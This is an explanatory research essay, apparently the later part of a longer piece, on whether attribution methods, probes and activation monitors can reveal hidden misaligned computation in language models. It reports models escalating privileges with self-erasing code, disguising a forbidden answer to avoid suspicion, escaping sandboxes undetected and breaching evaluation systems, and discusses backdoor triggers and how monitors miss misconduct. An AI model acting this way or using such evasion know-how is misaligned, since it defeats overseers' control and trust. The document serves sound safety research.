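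The model's actions did change in both cases, although its stated reasoning showed nothing wrong. It used forbidden macros in one and deleted a file in the other, and anyone who checked the script or the files could have seen this.

In two cases from Anthropic's internal use of earlier versions, even the stated reasoning was not clean:

- The model lacked permission to edit some files, so it planted code in a configuration file to gain extra privileges. It called the idea "sneaky" and designed the code to erase itself afterwards. As it ran the clean-up, an SAE latent for strategic manipulation was active.
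- The model accidentally saw the answer to its task in a database it had been told not to read. It submitted that answer but widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion, writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Latents for avoiding suspicion were active as it did so.

Anthropic did not see this kind of cover-up in the final version.

How Anthropic selected these latents matters because a method based on attribution to the output could overlook latents with little effect on it. For large-scale monitoring of training, Anthropic started from a list of concepts, such as deception and reward hacking. An automated pipeline found latents that distinguished pairs of texts with and without each concept, and the team added others it had noticed in individual transcripts. Anthropic then flagged transcripts in which a latent's peak activation was in the top 1% of a reference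 set. None of these steps requires the latent to affect the output. However, Anthropic did use gradient attribution to the output "in some cases" to find causally important latents, so some of the card's analyses rely on output-based methods.

One steering experiment shows how a gradient could understate a latent's effect on behaviour. In a session where the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials, a latent for unsafe and risky code was active. Steering away from this latent reduced the searching because the model went back to ordinary methods, and steering towards it also reduced the searching because the model refused to continue more often. The amount of searching must therefore peak somewhere in between, and the slope at a smooth peak is zero. A gradient taken near the peak would give the latent a score close to zero, even though strengthening or weakening the latent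 changes what the model does.

### Detecting reward hacking as the model writes

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tested whether activations can reveal reward hacking before an answer is complete. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, on reward-hacking examples, or on mixtures with 5% to 90% reward hacking. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the two unmixed versions, then trained a simple classifier to tell those versions apart. Their monitor averages the classifier's probabilities over all tokens and the last four layers, and flags an answer if the average is at least 0.5.

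The average probability generally rose with the share of reward-hacking data, including in the mixed models, which the monitor had not been trained on. The signal was strongest early in the written reasoning in Llama and near the end in Qwen.

The researchers write that the monitor can often detect reward hacking even when the output looks harmless or ambiguous. Their main measure cannot confirm this, because it compares the monitor's classifications with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers. If the monitor correctly detected hidden reward hacking in an answer that GPT-4o judged honest, the measure would count it as a false alarm. For models trained on 5% reward hacking, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 means perfect agreement. This high agreement shows that the internal signal tracks misbehaviour that is visible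 in the answers.

The classifier also learned to identify which version of a model had produced an activation. The two versions were trained on different kinds of text, so it may partly be detecting differences in style or topic.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without writing it down, so that part can't be read and inspected. At each step of it, they feed the final activation vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token.

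Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained GPT-2 Small to reason this way about 10,000 social situations, using a method called Coconut. Special tokens in the prompt acted as triggers. An "arming" trigger called for immoral reasoning followed by a moral answer. A "release" trigger had no effect alone, but together with the arming trigger it called for an immoral answer. GPT-4o judged the answers to 1,000 test situations:

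| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning the model trained on | Moral answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming only | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release only | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

With the arming trigger alone, the model gave 25 fewer moral answers per 1,000 than with no trigger. That gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but GPT-4o's judgments matched the correct labels only about 92% of the time. Behaviour was therefore nearly unchanged as measured by the number of moral answers, though the wording and token probabilities may have changed more.

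To look for an internal difference, Ramjee trained probes on the two conditions that include the release trigger, where the answers differ. Ramjee then tested whether the probes could distinguish the arming trigger alone from no trigger, where the answers are almost equally moral. Accuracy was 89.4% at the first reasoning vector and fell steadily to 58.3% at the sixth, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Ramjee's interpretation is that an immoral plan forms early and later steps suppress it.

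The experiment does not rule out that the probes merely detect a trace of the arming trigger. In both the training and test comparisons, only one side has that token in its prompt, and its trace could also fade with each step. The immoral answers don't rule this out either, because attention heads can access the trigger in the prompt when the model writes its answer. Swapping the reasoning vectors between two runs while leaving the prompts unchanged would test whether the vectors carry the immoral plan.

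However, *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that targeted changes to Coconut's reasoning vectors had little effect on the results, whereas similar changes to written reasoning had a large effect. The paper describes the vectors as placeholders for reasoning. If that is also true of Ramjee's model, the probes may be detecting information that the model hardly uses.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared written and hidden reasoning in a model with 1 billion parameters. They added the correct answer to some prompts as a hint and trained probes to detect when the model relied on it. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random case of reliance above a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance. On maths problems from a dataset they had not seen, the probes scored between 0.85 and 0.91, whether the model reasoned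 in words, in vectors or not at all. On unfamiliar general questions, they scored between 0.53 and 0.88.

The study counts a case as reliance only if the hint changed the model's answer, so it excludes internal changes that leave the answer the same. Suppose the model would have calculated 60 without a hint, but copies 60 from the hint when one is available. Its internal process may be quite different in the two runs, but the study records no reliance because the answer is the same. The problem of two sufficient causes therefore also affects the labels used to train the probes.

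### How closely do the cases fit?

The table ranks the cases from the closest fit to the loosest.

| Case | What stayed the same | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Arming trigger (Ramjee) | Share of moral answers, within 2.5 points | The probes may detect the trigger itself |
| 5% bad data (Wang and colleagues) | Misalignment score of 0% | Token probabilities probably changed |
| Reward-hacking GPT-4o (Wang and colleagues) | Misalignment score of 0% | Other tests found worse behaviour |
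| Unspoken test awareness (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | No mention of testing in the text | No matching response without the awareness |
| Concealment in Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Clean stated reasoning, in some cases | The actions changed |
| Reward-hacking monitor (Wilhelm and colleagues) | Nothing measured | The signal follows visible misbehaviour |
| Reliance on hints (Ferreira and colleagues) | Nothing | A changed answer is part of the definition |

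Ramjee's experiment comes first because it compares one model on matched prompts, measures the output in both conditions and includes a trigger that reveals the difference. But Ramjee deliberately trained a very small model to behave this way. The GPT-4o mixtures are a less exact example but a more realistic one, because nobody trained those models to hide anything and the latent's activation rose as a side effect of ordinary fine-tuning.

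None of these studies held an output score fixed and checked whether an attribution method scored the internal change near zero. They show that activations can reveal things a coarse test of behaviour misses, but not how often attribution would miss them too.

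## What does this mean for monitoring a model that may be misaligned?

The concern that attribution could overlook misaligned computation, meaning computation that serves aims the developers did not intend, rests on an argument:

1. An output attribution divides a change in an output score among the inputs or parts that produced it.
2. Misaligned computation may leave the monitored outputs unchanged.
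3. Attributions to those outputs will therefore not reveal that computation.

The claim about attributions holds by design for complete methods, but it constrains only the sum of the scores. Individual scores can be large and cancel, as they did for h₁ + h₂, so we should conclude only that attributions may fail to reveal the computation.

Whether a model's behaviour counts as "unchanged" depends on what it is compared with. Someone monitoring a model compares its answer with the one a well-behaved model would give, while an attribution compares the model with itself at some baseline. Suppose a model answers honestly only when its situation looks like a test. During a test, its answer matches a well-behaved model's, but an attribution could still give a large score to the signal that this is a test, because that signal produced the answer.

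The saturating function from earlier shows when ablating a test signal changes the model's answer. Let t be the test signal, h an ordinary tendency to answer honestly, and y = min(1, h + t), where y = 1 is an honest answer. If h = 0 and t = 1, ablating t lowers y from 1 to 0. If h and t are both 1, ablating t leaves y at 1, because h alone is enough to produce an honest answer.

Computation that the text never mentions can also affect the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd integer, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then steered it as in the rhyming test, using a description edited to say that even numbers were penalised. Odd answers became much more common, although the behaviour was brittle. An attribution to the number's token might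 well have found the reward formula.

The argument therefore applies to computation that has little effect on the chosen score, a narrower category than computation not described in the model's output.

### Four ways for the monitored outputs to match

Suppose a company compares two versions of a coding assistant, only one of which has an internal representation of planting security flaws.

If the two versions give the same output on every possible input, integrated gradients gives their inputs equal scores, and a hidden unit that no later computation uses scores zero. A probe or a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words, could still detect the representation. But the version with the representation would never plant a flaw unless someone changed its weights or activations. Testing can't confirm that the two versions' outputs match on every possible input.

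Outputs that match only on the tested inputs are more worrying, because the assistant might plant flaws when a prompt contains some trigger. Reading activations doesn't automatically solve this problem. In the earlier network with a hidden trigger, the extra unit was zero on every input without the trigger, so there was nothing to read. The outlook is better if some part of the mechanism runs all the time. Let c be a unit that equals 1 when the trigger is absent, and write the same network as

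B = x − 10 × ReLU(x − c).

At x = 0.8 and c = 1, the output is 0.8. The gradient with respect to c is zero, and patching in c from another tested input doesn't change the output, because c is 1 there too. Ablating c by setting it to zero does expose the mechanism, because the output falls to −7.2. Researchers couldn't train a probe for c on the tested inputs, because c never varies across them, but a method that describes activations without labelled examples might detect it.

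The output probabilities might also change while the sampled text looks the same. Suppose the chance of a planted flaw rises from 1 in 10 million requests to 1 in 10,000. A test of 1,000 requests would find no flaw about 90% of the time, but a million customer requests would produce about 100 flaws. Output attribution can explain this change if the score is the probability of the flawed code, but it will probably miss the change if the score covers only the tokens that the model is likely to write.

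The default settings of tools that explain outputs can exclude unlikely tokens. *Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal features contribute to its output. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, a software package for making these graphs, starts by default from at most ten candidate tokens, selected to cover 95% of the probability. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would usually fall outside that set. Activations can reveal more in such cases. For example, the toxic persona latent became more active in GPT-4o models that scored 0% for misalignment.

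Finally, the outputs might differ in ways that graders miss. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts on the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the many runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

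Attribution can work well in such cases once someone has picked out the suspicious action. In one test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. An attribution graph showed that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and this result outweighed the tool's. It is hard to find the right few tokens in a long session. The NLA helped here because its descriptions referred to deception at the misreported answer but not before it. The researchers interpreted this as the model registering the discrepancy, not as planning to deceive.

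### Isn't behaviour all that matters?

One could reasonably argue that a monitor should watch only what a model does, since only behaviour can harm anyone. A planted flaw does the same damage whatever the model's activations were, and a representation that never affects an action does no harm, however alarming it looks. Behaviour is also easier to check than a claim about what an activation means.

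A monitor sees only the model's behaviour so far, and that behaviour can change later. An unusual prompt, further training or a later point in the same conversation might change it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five such transcripts and found that the NLA's descriptions mentioned the language well before the model wrote in it. They suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

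Evidence about changes during training is weaker because the GPT-4o experiments compared separate models trained on different mixtures of data instead of following one model over time. They don't show that a model with a raised toxic persona latent would have gone on to misbehave. Wang and colleagues propose an early-warning system based on such latents, but leave to future research whether it can identify misalignment before it appears.

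The objection does set a reasonable standard. An internal reading is useful for monitoring if it predicts what the model will do in some situation that could arise, and researchers have to observe the model's behaviour to check that prediction.

### How much can visible reasoning still reveal?

The most convenient place to look for early signs of trouble is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Until recently, the evidence on it was fairly encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had difficulty controlling what they wrote there, which makes it harder for them to hide something from a reader.

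By the end of the year, the outlook for monitoring had worsened. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Its accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

One reason is that models need less written working to solve problems. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes on a broader set of tasks. The same team had earlier expected models to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

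Recent models are also better at leaving out content they are told to omit, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the two trends to different causes. Models that predict text better can do more without writing it down, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over what they write. The paper treats both abilities as imperfect proxies, but predicts that monitoring through written reasoning will get harder as models improve.

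Most of this evidence shows what models can do under instruction, not how often they do it in ordinary use. OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra's safety testing says that such models could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, mainly when instructed to. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning to carry out. An incriminating chain of thought is therefore still worth acting on, but a clean one is weak evidence that the model is behaving well, particularly on tasks it could do without writing out its reasoning.

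Monitoring activations could fill some of that gap. Ferreira and colleagues compared ways of detecting that a small model had relied on a hint, and found that a probe on the activations at the answer was the most consistent. Monitors that read the text performed as well as the probe on maths problems, where the written steps could contradict the answer.

### Explaining something other than the chosen answer

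The simplest remedy is to change the output score. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, score a harmful completion against a harmless one for the same prompt. For each completion, they estimate how much its loss would rise if an SAE latent went back to its average activation. (A higher loss means a less probable completion.) The estimate is

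δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d),

where a is the activation vector, ā its average, d the latent's direction and g the gradient of the loss. If g · d is −0.2 and the activation lies 3 units above average along d, then δ is 0.6, so the latent makes the completion more likely. Subtracting the figure for the harmless completion leaves what is specific to the harmful one.

The same latent ranked first in a model that gave bad health advice and in another that agreed with users too readily. This latent responds to inflammatory political writing.

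This remedy works for outputs that differ in probability, but researchers have to know which harmful completion to score. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also think attribution works best on completions the model itself has produced. If the harmful completion is too rare to turn up in samples, researchers have to write it themselves. Like attribution patching, the estimate is also weak on a plateau.

Another option is to explain an internal quantity instead of an output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) calls the usual reliance on next-token logits a "token bottleneck". If a model reads toxic text and continues it safely, an attribution graph for the next token explains the safe continuation, but not how the model recognised the toxicity. The paper's method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, takes a probe's score as the number to explain:

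s = w · h + b,

where h is the activation vector and w and b are what the probe has learned.

In the toy network where h₁ equals the input x but the output ignores h₁, attribution to the output gives h₁ a value of zero. A probe that reads only h₁ has the score s = h₁, and attribution to s traces the whole score back to x.

Because a linear probe is a weighted sum, researchers can divide its score exactly among its input activations. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for probes that predict a relation. Each activation's contribution is its value times the difference between the probe's weight for the predicted relation and its weight for an alternative. For example, an activation of 0.5 with a weight difference of 2 contributes +1. Adding up the contributions by attention head, and then by source token, shows how much each head and token contributed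 to the prediction.

The attribution target can also be a later feature, such as an SAE latent for deception. If an early unit adds 5 to that latent and later layers cancel the effect before it reaches the logits, the unit's attribution to the output is zero, but its attribution to the latent is 5.

Explaining an internal target shows what produced a reading, but not whether the reading affects the model's behaviour. Any fault in the probe also carries over to the explanation. In Ramjee's GPT-2 experiment, the probes might have detected an immoral plan or only a trace of the trigger word. Attribution to the probe's score would probably point to the trigger in both cases, because the trigger would also have caused the plan. Researchers also can only build probes for concepts they have thought of.

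Testing a wider range of inputs needs no access to activations. It is the only remedy here that can show the model misbehaving without any intervention, and the most revealing inputs may be ones nobody planned. For example, AISI once made a cybersecurity test impossible to solve by setting it up incorrectly. The model being tested tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which triggered a security alert.

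However, running more tests doesn't necessarily make them more realistic. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Even a million prompts could fail to show how a model behaves outside tests if they all look like tests.

### Comparing checkpoints before filtering

A developer has something that an outside user lacks, which is saved copies of the model from different stages of training. Comparing their activations can expose a change even when no known test shows one. A routine version would take four steps:

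1. Run the earlier and later checkpoints on the same text.
2. Calculate how much the average activation of each SAE latent has changed.
3. Read what the latents with the largest changes respond to.
4. Steer with the suspicious ones, and test the model on inputs where they might matter.

Wang and colleagues also ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts known to elicit misalignment. The toxic persona latent and three latents for sarcastic characters still ranked in the top 100 out of 2.1 million. Someone reading that list might have become suspicious without seeing any misaligned answers. But the researchers don't know how well the steering step would work if nobody knew what misbehaviour to look for.

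The list of changed latents should include those that became less active as well as those that became more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the latents whose activation fell most when GPT-4o was trained on bad advice. Several relate to being a helpful assistant, and in the experiments these helped to cause aligned behaviour. A monitor that looked only for new signs of malice would miss a drop in the latents that had been restraining it.

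Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. The fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the misaligned latents were likely to be among the biggest changes. A full training run alters many things at once and may change the activations so much that an SAE trained on the earlier checkpoint no longer describes the later one well. Comparing the two checkpoints also won't reveal a problem they share.

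One way to narrow down thousands of changed latents is to keep only those that affect the current output, though this discards changes that leave the output the same. Some evidence supports this filter. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the 100 latents with the highest attribution to misaligned completions with the 100 whose activations had changed most. More of the high-attribution latents could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

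But they were explaining misbehaviour they had already observed. When the aim is to find misbehaviour that hasn't appeared yet, the same filter removes the latents that matter most: those that have changed a great deal but don't yet affect what the model writes. People can also apply such a filter without choosing to. The attribution-graph package, for instance, prunes features by cumulative influence by default, so someone looking at the finished graph may never learn which features were removed.

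It is safer to rank latents by how much they changed and read the top of that list before calculating their effects. A latent with a large change and almost no attribution should get extra attention. Most such latents will probably be harmless, but the attribution score can't identify which ones.

Steering is a better filter than attribution to the current output, because it tests what a latent could do if it were more active. But the result still depends on which behaviour researchers measure. Wang and colleagues kept only the latents that most strongly controlled misalignment, so they could have discarded a latent that controlled some other kind of misconduct.

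### False alarms

Reading activations at scale runs into a problem of numbers. As an illustration, suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 transcripts contain hidden misconduct, and that a probe detects 95% of these cases while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest:

| | Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 100 | 95 |
| No misconduct | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged transcripts contain misconduct, so a reviewer would have to read about 106 of them to find one real case. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 while the detection rate stayed the same.

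Counting flagged transcripts instead of reading them doesn't help much. The number of false alarms in a batch of a million transcripts would typically vary by about 100 by chance, as many as there are real cases. Comparing flag rates between two checkpoints could reveal that misconduct had become common, but not that it had risen from zero to 100 in a million.

The flags can still make a search much easier, because reading the 10,094 flagged transcripts takes about a hundredth of the effort of reading all million and would uncover 95 of the 100 cases. Using the flags to train the model is riskier, because training against a measurement of the model's internals can make that measurement less informative.

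A further check on the flagged transcripts would help most if it failed for different reasons than the probe. If it had the same error rates as the probe and made its mistakes independently, about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain. But independence is hard to achieve, because several methods can flag the same innocent text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work at Anthropic, it flagged two for awareness of being tested. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, which a probe for the same concept might easily have flagged too.
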